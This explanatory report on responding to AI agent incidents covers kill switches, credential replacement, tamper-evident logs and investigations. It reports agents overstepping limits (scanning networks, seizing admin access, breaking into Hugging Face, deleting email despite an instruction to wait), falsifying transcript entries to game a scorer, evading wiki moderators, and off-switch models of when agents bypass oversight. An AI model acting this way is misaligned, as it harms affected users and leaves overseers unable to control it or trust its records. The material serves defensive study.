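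Before replacing any credentials, staff should cut off the agent and secure the store that will hold the new passwords, working from a machine that the agent never controlled. If the agent can still read the store, it gets the new passwords too. Staff can then replace the signing key, revoke existing tokens, delete unknown accounts and change the remaining passwords. Any later attempt to use an old credential is a useful warning, although some attempts will come from programs that nobody updated.

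A rehearsal finds the programs that break when credentials change, while there is time to fix them. The booking firm could replace all its credentials on a quiet Sunday and note what stops working, which might be the program that prints invoices or the one that copies the backups. It should change the emergency account last, after two people have logged in with their new credentials, because a mistake in a mass replacement can lock everyone out at once.

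## Stopping a running system

Staff have to stop an agent before they replace the credentials it may have copied. Scribner (2026), in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so unplugging one machine does not stop them. Stopping a system requires four things: someone must learn of the fault, someone must have the authority to stop the system, that person must have a control that works, and the control must reach every running copy. If any of these is missing, at least part of the system keeps running.

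### OpenAI's decisions in June and July 2026

On 27 June, the day after agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's package server, a monitoring tool alerted staff that something was scanning the research network. OpenAI reports that responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation, whose agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation was unnecessary. The agents continued for another week, until they overloaded the server.

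The alert worked, and the responders understood much of what they saw. Their advice is more understandable because an attack test is bound to produce some aggressive behaviour, and they had not yet found the agents' administrator accounts. But what they learned about the message board did not reach the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July. Those leaders had the authority to keep the evaluations stopped but no good reason to do so.

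| Date | What staff stopped | What kept running or restarted |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Nothing | The evaluation |
| 5 July | The package server | Cybersecurity evaluations, from 7 July |
| 19 July | Active ExploitGym runs, starting at 17:37 UTC | Other jobs using the research models |
| 20 July | All use of ExploitGym | Other jobs using the research models |
| 23 July | Every known job using the research model's family | At least one saved version |
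| 25 July | All training and use of the research model and its derivatives | At least one saved version |
| 29 July | The remaining saved version | Nothing further reported |

On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the first alert and the first stop. Responders then had to stop both the evaluation and the programs that the models had started. They shut down six of these programs early the next morning.

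OpenAI also locked the model's files on 23 July so nobody could start new copies. Two days later it still had training and other work to stop, which suggests that the first sweep missed some of it. The version that staff found on 29 July received little traffic, and such copies are easy to overlook because they rarely set off alarms. OpenAI is the only source for these later stops. The independent review, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), covers events only up to 13 July.

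A company can require each copy of an AI system to request permission to continue, say every ten minutes, and to shut down if it doesn't receive it. Staff can then stop every copy, including forgotten ones, by refusing all further requests. Scribner describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, to build a similar check into AI chips so that they run only with a valid licence. However, if the service that grants permission fails, every healthy copy stops too. An agent with administrator access might also be able to grant itself permission.

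### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI now uses AI monitors to read the reasoning and actions of its agents during training and evaluation. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the responders cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also building a system to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page, and tools to halt every run of a chosen agent or test at once. It promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous in severe cases.

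The rule makes pausing the default when staff are unsure. In June, responders needed a reason to stop the evaluation. If the rule had applied to the first alert on 19 July, the pause would have come by 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the 956 secrets. This assumes that the alert would have counted as severe and that the pause would have worked on agents that were taking over the cluster.

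Pausing on suspicion makes sense when a pause does much less harm than a missed fault. Suppose that stopping the booking firm's agent for an hour costs 500 dollars and a runaway agent would do 50,000 dollars of damage in that hour. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above 500/50,000, or 1%. An internal evaluation serves no customers, so pausing one mainly causes delay.

Pausing training is more expensive. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, its first pause in development over safety concerns. The company said the pause was partly due to the abilities of a new model, Astra, and that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident.

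The 30-minute rule depends on the monitor noticing the fault. OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but this was a retrospective test on a case the company had already studied closely. Anthropic's results on harder cases are less encouraging. According to Scribner, Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. It caught eight attacks every time and never caught half of the 40. Thirty minutes is also far too long to stop accidents like the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

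### An agent that kept deleting email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, noticed a fault in her own agent and had full authority to stop it, but the first control she tried did not work.

Yue ran the agent OpenClaw on her Mac mini. She had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026). It had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. When she connected it to her much larger real inbox, it started deleting emails without asking. She repeatedly told it to stop but could not halt it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her saying the agent stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host".

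The accounts differ on the damage. TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, Goldman (2026) writes that it deleted the entire inbox, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it attempted to delete emails. All rely on what Yue posted, so the number is uncertain, but they agree that she had to stop the agent at the computer.

Yue attributed the failure to context compaction. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so the software condenses the earlier part of a long session. The large inbox triggered this, and the agent lost the instruction to wait for approval. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* adds that Yue had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, and thought she might have missed one.

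Compaction explains why the agent stopped asking for approval, but not why the messages Yue sent from her phone had no effect. The agent may not have read them until it finished a batch of deletions, or it may have read them and carried on. Unlike sending a message, which works only if the model reads it and complies, ending the process works whatever the model does. Yue needed a way to end the process from her phone, or to revoke the agent's access to her email.

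Some vendors sell controls of this kind. Scribner describes one from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that can halt one request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. A buyer should test that claim under a realistic load, because Yue's weeks of success with a small inbox were a poor guide to what would happen with a large one.

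### How quickly organisations think they could stop

ISACA (2026), a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, asked more than 3,400 people in these fields how quickly their organisations could halt an AI system after a security incident. Of these, 56% did not know, 32% thought it would take an hour or less, and 7% thought it would take longer. Among 681 respondents in Europe, surveyed in February, 59% did not know and 21% said they could halt a system within half an hour.

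A fifth of all respondents did not know who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm. In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding an AI system. Only 12% said that it had one and tested it regularly. Because 32% expected to stop a system within an hour, at least 20% of respondents expected to do so without reporting a regularly tested process.

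An organisation may be able to stop its system even if a respondent answered "don't know", because an auditor may be unaware of a control that the engineers use every week. But if the person who receives the alert doesn't know, the organisation loses time while that person looks for someone who does. Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* reports an October 2026 survey by Salt Security in which only 17.5% could interrupt agents automatically. Salt Security sells security products, so the ISACA figures are better evidence.

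### The off-switch game

The agents discussed so far had no particular reason to prevent a stop. Almost any goal might give an agent such a reason, because it cannot finish its task after someone switches it off. In laboratory experiments, some models have interfered with a shutdown to finish a task. Scribner reports that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

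*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent has a reason to leave its off switch alone. In the paper's model, the agent wants what is best for a person but is unsure whether the one action it is considering would be good for them. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. The person knows whether the action is good and stops it if it is bad.

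Suppose the agent believes the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −20.

| The agent's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the person decide | +10 | 0 | +6 |

Suppose an agent is considering an action with a 60% chance of a good outcome, worth 10, and a 40% chance of a bad outcome, worth −20. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching itself off is worth 0. Letting a person decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person allows the good outcome and blocks the bad one, so the agent gains 6 over its best alternative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that letting the person decide is never worse than the alternatives if the person decides rationally, and is strictly better if the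 agent also thinks the action could turn out either way.

The result weakens when the person makes mistakes. Suppose the person chooses wrongly a fraction e of the time, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6(1 − e) − 8e = 6 − 14e, which is positive until e reaches about 43%. Above that, the agent would switch itself off, which is safe enough.

A more confident agent has more reason to bypass the person overseeing it. If it puts the chance of a good outcome at 90%, acting is worth 9 − 2 = 7 and waiting is worth 9 − 11e, where e is the person's error rate. The agent therefore does better by bypassing the person once e exceeds about 18%. If it is certain that the action is good, any chance of a mistaken stop is reason enough. Bypassing the person is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which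 should not offer the child an off switch. Bypassing the person is dangerous when the agent is wrongly certain. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when the person is imperfectly rational, the agent will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. More uncertainty is not always better, because an agent that doubts everything is of little use.

The result can also fail when the person decides without error but the agent knows something they don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has code for deleting files. The person knows whether their computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows which one the code was written for. All four combinations of computer and code are equally likely.

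| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best by saying yes only on the new system, for an average value of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair do better if the assistant runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The assistant therefore has a reason to bypass the person, even though both want the same thing and neither makes a mistake.

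If the assistant could pass on everything it knows, it could safely leave every decision to the person. But passing on only part of it can make the assistant defer less, as Garber and colleagues show. A request for approval should therefore include what the assistant has found out as well as the action it proposes.

Both models also assume that asking a person has no downside, which is untrue when a server is failing at three in the morning and the answer may be slow. More importantly, they assume that the agent wants what the person wants. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and the off-switch game does not imply that such an agent will leave its controls alone. The game supports training agents to be uncertain about what people want, but a firm should still keep the switch where the agent cannot reach it.

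### When stopping does harm

Switching off a self-driving car in the fast lane is dangerous, so it has to pull over first. Stopping a software agent partway through a task can also cause problems. If the booking firm's agent stops halfway through an update, the server may not start again. If it stops between sending a refund and recording it, staff have to find out whether the money went out. The firm therefore needs a normal stop, which lets the agent finish its current step and start nothing new, and an immediate stop for when the current step is causing damage.

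Harm can also build up after a clean stop. The agent runs the nightly backup, so if it were stopped for three days, that period's bookings would have no copy. Nobody would answer alarms at night. The more work the agent does, the more disruption a false alarm causes, and the longer staff will hesitate before stopping it.

The firm may not get to choose when the agent stops. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes three bills introduced in the US Congress between July and September 2026. One, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to throttle, suspend or shut down systems at risk of causing catastrophic damage. The developers' customers would lose the service, and McEachran warns that organisations need a plan for this.

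### A safe reduced mode

A safe reduced mode switches off the most dangerous actions while essential work continues. AWS's engineers did something similar in October 2025 when they turned off the automatic removal of equipment. The booking firm could prepare a mode like the one below.

| Work | Normal running | Reduced mode | Agent fully stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking bookings | Booking software | Booking software | Booking software |
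| Night alarms | Agent repairs the fault | Agent wakes a person | Outside monitoring service wakes a person |
| Refunds | Agent sends them | Agent drafts them and a person sends them | A person drafts and sends them |
| Updates | Agent installs them | Wait, unless urgent | Wait, unless urgent |
| Deletions | Agent carries them out | None | None |
| Nightly backup | Agent runs it | A simple scheduled program runs it | The same program runs it |

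For the backup row, the firm has to move the job in advance to a program that runs without the agent, and it may as well use that program all the time. For the refund row, the firm needs a person who still knows how to issue a refund.

The agent's permissions must set these limits, because the agent could lose an instruction, as Yue's did. The firm could prepare a second credential that can read the servers but not change them, and write a short procedure for revoking the normal one. Staff should also cancel anything the agent has scheduled, since a queued email will still go out after the agent's credential changes.

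Reduced mode suits an agent that is making mistakes. It is riskier if the agent may be working against the firm or following an attacker's instructions, because even an agent that can only read can copy customers' data or send false alarms. In that case the firm should stop the agent completely and use the last column.

Preparing a reduced mode also makes it easier to decide to stop. If reduced mode costs the firm 50 dollars an hour instead of 500 and prevents the same damage, switching becomes worthwhile once the chance of a real fault reaches 0.1%, rather than 1%. Staff can then act on a weak signal, such as an agent scanning a network it has no reason to scan.

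Reduced mode needs a time limit because postponing work creates risks. The firm might manage without refunds for three days and without routine updates for two weeks, but a serious security flaw could make an update necessary within hours. The firm should also decide in advance who can approve a return to normal running and what that person must see first. That person could restore the agent's permissions one at a time, starting with those for the actions that are easiest to undo.

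## Logs, monitoring and the tools that read them

Before restoring its agent's permissions, the booking firm needs to know what the agent did. Its staff can check the logs, alerts from monitoring tools and, increasingly, AI summaries of logs too long for people to read. Any of these can fail. The system may have recorded nothing, an alert may have reached nobody, or the record may be false. The record may also be accurate and complete but far longer than the staff can read.

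### Events that nobody recorded

In August 2025 Zack Korman, of the security company Pistachio, reported a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's documents to answer questions. Copilot could summarise a file without leaving an entry in the audit log, which lists who opened which file and when. Korman wrote that this could happen by accident. Microsoft fixed the fault that month but, according to Korman, did not plan to tell its customers.

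A gap like this is hard to notice because the rest of the log looks normal. Suppose an employee leaves the booking firm for a competitor, and the owner checks which customer files that person opened in their last month. The log lists 12 files, but the employee also had an AI assistant summarise 30 others. The owner warns 12 dentists and wrongly reassures the other 30. Fixing the software later doesn't add the missing entries, so the older part of the log cannot show that nobody opened a particular file.

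OpenAI kept much fuller records of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but these had gaps too. Wijk and colleagues, the investigators from METR and Redwood Research, worked mainly from transcripts, which contain an agent's reasoning, its commands and the results. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for the actions in between. The investigators estimated these from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. The median error was 12 seconds across about 139,000 test cases, but the largest was about nine hours. Some transcripts also stopped early, and an agent's transcript lost its latest part whenever the agent's working environment reset.

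Wijk and colleagues estimated how much was missing from the transcripts by comparing them with a separate record, the agents' message board. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They found the action for 93 messages, identified a likely author for six more, and could not trace the last. They concluded that the transcripts covered nearly all the agents on the board and a little over 90% of what those agents did there.

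An earlier version of the same check had revealed a much larger gap. OpenAI had first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it chose by searching for signs of the break-in. They contained only about 30% of the relevant activity, but reading them alone would not have shown this.

The booking firm can run a similar check with its payment company's records. Each month, someone picks 20 payments from the payment company's list and looks for each one in the agent's log. If the log is missing a tenth of all payments, the chance that the sample includes at least one missing payment is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

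### Alerts that reached nobody

A complete record helps during an incident only if someone reads it. Before July 2026, OpenAI used AI models to monitor its agents' reasoning, but it says it had focused on agents doing internal coding, not research. The monitor was not running on the cybersecurity evaluations. The agents described their plans in their reasoning, often quite openly, but nobody was reading it. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have given more than a day's warning of the breach.

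Some warnings did reach people. Staff saw the scanning alert of 27 June and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

The break-in at Hugging Face took place over a weekend. The company afterwards changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. It has not said how long its first alert went unanswered, but the change suggests that weekend coverage had been inadequate.

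Paging people for everything would flood them with false alarms, and they would start to dismiss alerts quickly, including the real ones. Suppose a monitor reads 10,000 agent runs a day, of which 10 contain a real fault. It catches 90% of the faults and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy runs. Staff then receive 9 real alerts and about 100 false ones each day, so only about 8% of alerts are real. If each alert takes 15 minutes to check, a day's alerts take about 27 hours of work. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 10 false alerts a day, and nearly half of all alerts would be real. Improving the catch rate from 90% to 100% would add one real alert a day and would not reduce the workload.

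Other agents might also have raised an alarm. Many of the agents in the July incident recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some had doubts about its ethics. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered telling a human, but none did so. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and another saw no way to report anything. A company can remove the second obstacle by giving every agent a simple way to message staff, though an agent that is cheating may not use it.

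Monitoring can also miss a fault while it is running. In September 2026, news outlets reported that AI agents had taken over parts of a German wiki and used them as a message board. About half the accounts had names implying a link to OpenAI, and server logs showed that much of the traffic came from the cloud platform OpenAI uses. The Next Web points out that anyone can choose such a name and that many other companies use the platform. It finds the agents' behaviour more telling, since they shared ways around restrictions and set up backup pages once moderators began deleting their work. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sent the European Commission an incident report about the wiki, which leaves little doubt that the company's agents were involved.

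OpenAI had accepted a 20% increase in computing for its new safety monitoring, but The Next Web notes that it did not reveal the wiki activity. The monitoring may not have covered those agents, or may have started too late. Outsiders could piece together what happened because the edits and server logs were public. The delay also has legal consequences, because the EU's AI Act requires providers of the models that pose the greatest risks to report serious incidents within 15 days and the most severe within two, which they can't do until they notice the incident. The Commission would not say when OpenAI's report arrived.

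### Records that agents falsified

Some of the agents in the July incident put false entries in their own transcripts. Wijk and colleagues reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and found clear evidence in at least 96 (roughly 7%) that an agent had falsified the record of a command or its result. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot. In one, the transcript shows a command printing a different word from the one it should have printed. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the search missed a few cases the investigators already knew about.

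The agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer, not the investigators or OpenAI's staff. A paper about the test had led them to expect that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had cheated, but OpenAI's scorer never did this. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and in every case where the investigators saw a reason, it was the scorer. Searches for agents planning to deceive people found only rare and weak examples.

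This is somewhat reassuring about the agents' motives but less helpful for the repair, because a false entry meant for a program will also mislead a person who reads it.

OpenAI acknowledges in its report that agents tried to tamper with their logs, but concludes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the altered results in transcripts that OpenAI supplied, unless its graders and monitors read a different log. Wijk and colleagues give specific examples, so their evidence on whether false entries existed is stronger. Neither report identifies a false entry that changed a score or prevented an alert.

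Some of the agents also edited or deleted log files on the machines where they worked. This did not affect the transcripts, because OpenAI produced those by a separate mechanism. The investigators found no successful change to an earlier entry in any transcript up to 13 July, though they could not rule one out.

The message board was less well protected. Agents gained administrator access to the server that held it on 13 July, and OpenAI did not make the investigators' copy until 20 July, so for up to a week agents could have altered evidence about their own behaviour. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that they did, partly because the agents had little reason to.

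### An agent's account of its own mistake

Asking the agent is the quickest way to get an explanation after an incident, but its answer can be wrong. The agent replies in clear sentences and often apologises. PocketOS's founder published a written confession from the agent that had deleted the company's data. Replit's agent told its user that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback then worked.

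A language model's account of its own earlier action is weak evidence because the model has little reliable access to what caused that action. If asked why it deleted a database, it produces an explanation that fits the text in its context, including the question. If the question is "Why did you ignore the rules?", the model will probably answer as if it had ignored them, even if the software had dropped the rules from its context an hour earlier.

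The agent may also have lost its memory of part of the session. After a reset, one agent in the July incident found messages it had written but did not remember sending. Its explanation would have omitted those messages or guessed at the reason for them. An agent can also sincerely give a wrong explanation. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents could have explained that they needed to get past a check on their transcripts, when no such check existed.

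The reasoning an agent wrote before it acted is better evidence than an account it gives later, because nobody had yet asked it to justify anything. It is still only evidence of what the agent wrote, so staff need to compare it with the commands and their effects. A later account can be a useful list of things to look into. If the booking firm's agent reports that it deleted three files, staff should look up those deletions in the hosting company's records and check for any others.

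### How a tamper-evident log works

A tamper-evident log is a record built so that people can detect later changes to it. It relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints that a program calculates from text. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing even one character almost certainly gives a different one.

The program calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

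hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Each hash therefore depends on every earlier entry. The program also sends the latest hash to a place that the agent cannot reach.

A simplified example shows why both parts are necessary. Suppose the booking firm logs three refunds, starting with a hash of 0. For each refund, it multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the refund in dollars, and keeps the last three digits as the new hash. The agent mistakenly sends 600 dollars in the second refund and later changes the log entry to 60.

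| Entry | Original refund | Original hash | Refund after the change | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 060 | 60 | 060 |
| 2 | 600 | 020 | 60 | 480 |
| 3 | 60 | 200 | 60 | 420 |

For the original second entry, 7 × 60 + 600 = 1,020, so the hash is 020. If the agent changes only the refund and leaves the hash, anyone who repeats the calculation gets 480 instead of 020. A more careful agent also recalculates the second and third hashes. The log is then consistent, and nobody could detect the change from the log alone. But the firm had already sent the original final hash, 200, to its second supplier, and the altered log ends in 420, so comparing the two reveals the change.

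The mismatch shows that someone changed the log, but not where. If the firm keeps every hash with the second supplier, it can see that hash 060 still matches and hash 020 does not, so the change must be in the second entry. To recover the original amount, the firm also needs a copy of the entries.

The toy rule is easy to cheat. If the agent also changed the third refund to 840, the calculation would be 7 × 480 + 840 = 4,200, and the log would end in 200 again. A real hash function such as SHA-256 produces a number 256 binary digits long, and no published method can find a substitute entry that gives the same result.

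The firm must also decide how often to send the latest hash. If it sends one only at midnight, an agent can rewrite the log of anything it has done since the previous midnight without leaving a trace. Sending one every minute shortens that period to a minute. At that rate, a day's hashes take up about 46 kilobytes at 32 bytes each, so storage is no reason to send them less often.

Even a perfect hash chain cannot detect an event that nobody recorded or an entry that was false when the program wrote it. If Copilot's missing entries had belonged to such a log, every hash would still have matched. The hashes would also have matched for the false results in the OpenAI transcripts, which might have made people trust them more. If the booking firm's agent had logged the second refund as 60 dollars from the start, only the payment company's record would have shown that 600 dollars went out. The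 firm therefore needs the chain to protect its own log and the payment company's record to check whether the log is accurate.

### More records than people can read

The copy of the message board that OpenAI gave the investigators held about 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files that agents had split up to share, and the rest included about 63,000 messages. The 1,300 transcripts were longer, and many ran to millions of tokens, the pieces of words a model reads and writes. If they averaged 2 million tokens, at about three-quarters of a word per token, the transcripts contained nearly 2 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to finish them.

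Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had planned on two, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data.

| Visit in 2026 | What they had | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then about 285; the full message board on the last day | Too little for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, with time to decode shared files and estimate times | The transcripts covered only a minority of the activity |
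| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | Nearly the full sequence of events; agents had falsified some results |

The investigators discovered the falsified results only on the third visit, after an earlier search for deception had missed them. If the work had ended after the planned two days, their report would have left out one of its most important findings.

The investigators could cover so much only by giving most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which they describe as often unreliable. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and they did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was too much to check thoroughly.

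Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's errors were one-sided, as it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent in the incident had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI agent review the summary, it suggested that the summary might have made the behaviour sound too alarming.

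GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had. Since models from the same developer tend to share mistakes, having another company's model do part of the reading would have been a useful check.

The investigators argue that nobody could have done the work in that time without AI, and the 65-year estimate supports them. They also expect that a careful human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. One way to measure what an AI reader misses is to plant known events. If staff hide 20 false entries in a copy of the log and the reader finds 16, it has found 80% of them. If it also finds 96 real cases of tampering, the true number is probably nearer 96/0.8 = 120. This estimate is too low if real tampering is harder to spot than the planted entries,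 which is likely when an agent has taken care to hide it.

### Who sets the terms of an investigation

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI asked to add. The questions covered what the agents did and why, but not how well OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation worked, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The investigators could not run the research model that powered about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it allowed them to quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

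Critics consider these terms too restrictive. In the AI Now Institute's *After OpenAI’s Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist and a former OpenAI employee, points out that outside experts get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have trade secrets to protect. OpenAI also decides whether to invite anyone after the next incident, which gives investigators who want to return a reason to be gentle.

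Wijk and colleagues admit to part of this. They write that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions while drafting and negotiating what to remove. They still stand by their conclusions, and state that OpenAI removed nothing important to them beyond what the report marks. They also credit OpenAI with sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and answering questions during a busy period, and call the exercise a strong precedent.

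The terms seem to have restricted which questions the investigators could answer more than they restricted the answers themselves. The investigators published the falsified results, which are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own report, and were open about the weaknesses of their data. The more serious omission is that they did not answer the question about a wider pattern. According to Fortune, two members of the US Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan says the company refused to answer. The German wiki case became public in September.

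METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and allow deeper investigation of the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A standing arrangement would also save time. Wijk and colleagues spent part of their six days finding out what data existed and how OpenAI had selected it, and a company could settle most of that before an incident.

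### When the AI model refuses to read the evidence

Hugging Face's responders also had too much to read, with more than 17,000 events in their log of the attack. They wanted AI models to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. They first tried leading commercial models hosted by other companies, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands.

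The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own computers. Their analysis took hours, and they say it would usually take days. Running the model themselves also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

There is a good case for the filters. A provider sees the text of a request but usually cannot tell who sent it or why. An attacker could submit the same log to find out why an attack had stalled and what to try next. The filters might also have prevented this break-in. OpenAI had switched them off for its evaluations, and Wijk and colleagues think the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Hugging Face itself says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

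The filters put defenders at a disadvantage because an attacker can use an open-weight model from the start. Providers could reduce this disadvantage by making exceptions for people they know. When the filters hindered the METR and Redwood investigation, OpenAI gave the investigators unfiltered access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which they call crucial to their work. But they were working in OpenAI's offices by invitation. A company that discovers a break-in on a Saturday night is unlikely to get an exception before morning unless it has arranged one in advance.

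Hugging Face did not name the providers that blocked its requests, though it said it was sharing its experience with them. OpenAI's report on the incident does not discuss the refusals, so it is unclear whether any provider has changed its rules in response.

Hugging Face advises other companies to have a capable model tested and ready to run on their own equipment before an incident. The test should use a real attack log, because a model that summarises ordinary server logs may still refuse one full of attack commands. Staff should choose an old incident they already understand, so that they can spot the model's mistakes. They should store the model's files, and the instructions for running it, where the company's own agents cannot change them.

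A twelve-person firm probably cannot afford the hardware for a large model. It could rent a machine from its second supplier when it needs one, or make an arrangement in advance with a security company that already has a suitable model. Both options send the log outside the firm, so staff should first remove any passwords and keys that still work. A smaller model on a laptop may be able to sort a few thousand entries by type, which would at least show a person where to start reading.

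The firm should give whichever model it uses a copy of the log and no permission to change anything. The attacker or the faulty agent wrote part of the log, and the model may mistake that text for instructions. If the model can only read a copy, the worst result is a misleading summary, which staff can check against the original.

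## Staff who can take over

An AI summary of a log helps only if someone can tell when it is wrong. Backups, emergency accounts and stop controls also need a person who knows how to use them. At the booking firm, that person was the engineer who left in the spring, and the agent has done the work since.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people the hardest cases while taking away the practice that prepared them to handle those cases. Her examples came mostly from industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) collects much of the later evidence. The table sets out the argument step by step.

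| Step | How well researchers have tested it |
|---|---|
| Engineers automate what they can specify and leave people the rest, including faults nobody foresaw | An observation about design, not a tested claim |
| People watch the system instead of running it, and they watch badly | Well tested: even motivated people cannot watch a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour |
| Skills fade when people do not use them | Well tested in general; disputed for work with AI |
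| People who only watch lack an up-to-date picture of the process | Studied, as a separate problem from fading skill |
| People take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual | Follows from the situation; hard to test |
| New staff never learn to do the work by hand | Partly tested, in short trials |

Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice with real faults.

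The evidence on fading skills suggests that software repair skills are especially likely to fade. Gan and Gan cite research in which mental skills faded faster than physical ones. Airline pilots who relied on automation kept their aircraft-handling skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. Restoring a database takes almost entirely thinking skills. In a test of 126 airline pilots, recent flying predicted the quality of a manual approach better than total experience did, so even staff with long experience may not be able to take over without recent practice.

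No study has yet followed one group of workers from a change in their practice to how they later perform when working alone and how long they need to recover. Each study below covers part of this sequence.

### Doctors who used AI to find growths

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a tool and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

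The doctors, who averaged more than 27 years of experience, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 examinations after. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

The study was not randomised, and the two groups of patients differed. Those in the later group were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall in detection remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists other published objections, including that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. They may simply have looked less carefully. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and these adenomas matter most to patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review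 of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that clinicians had lost skill.

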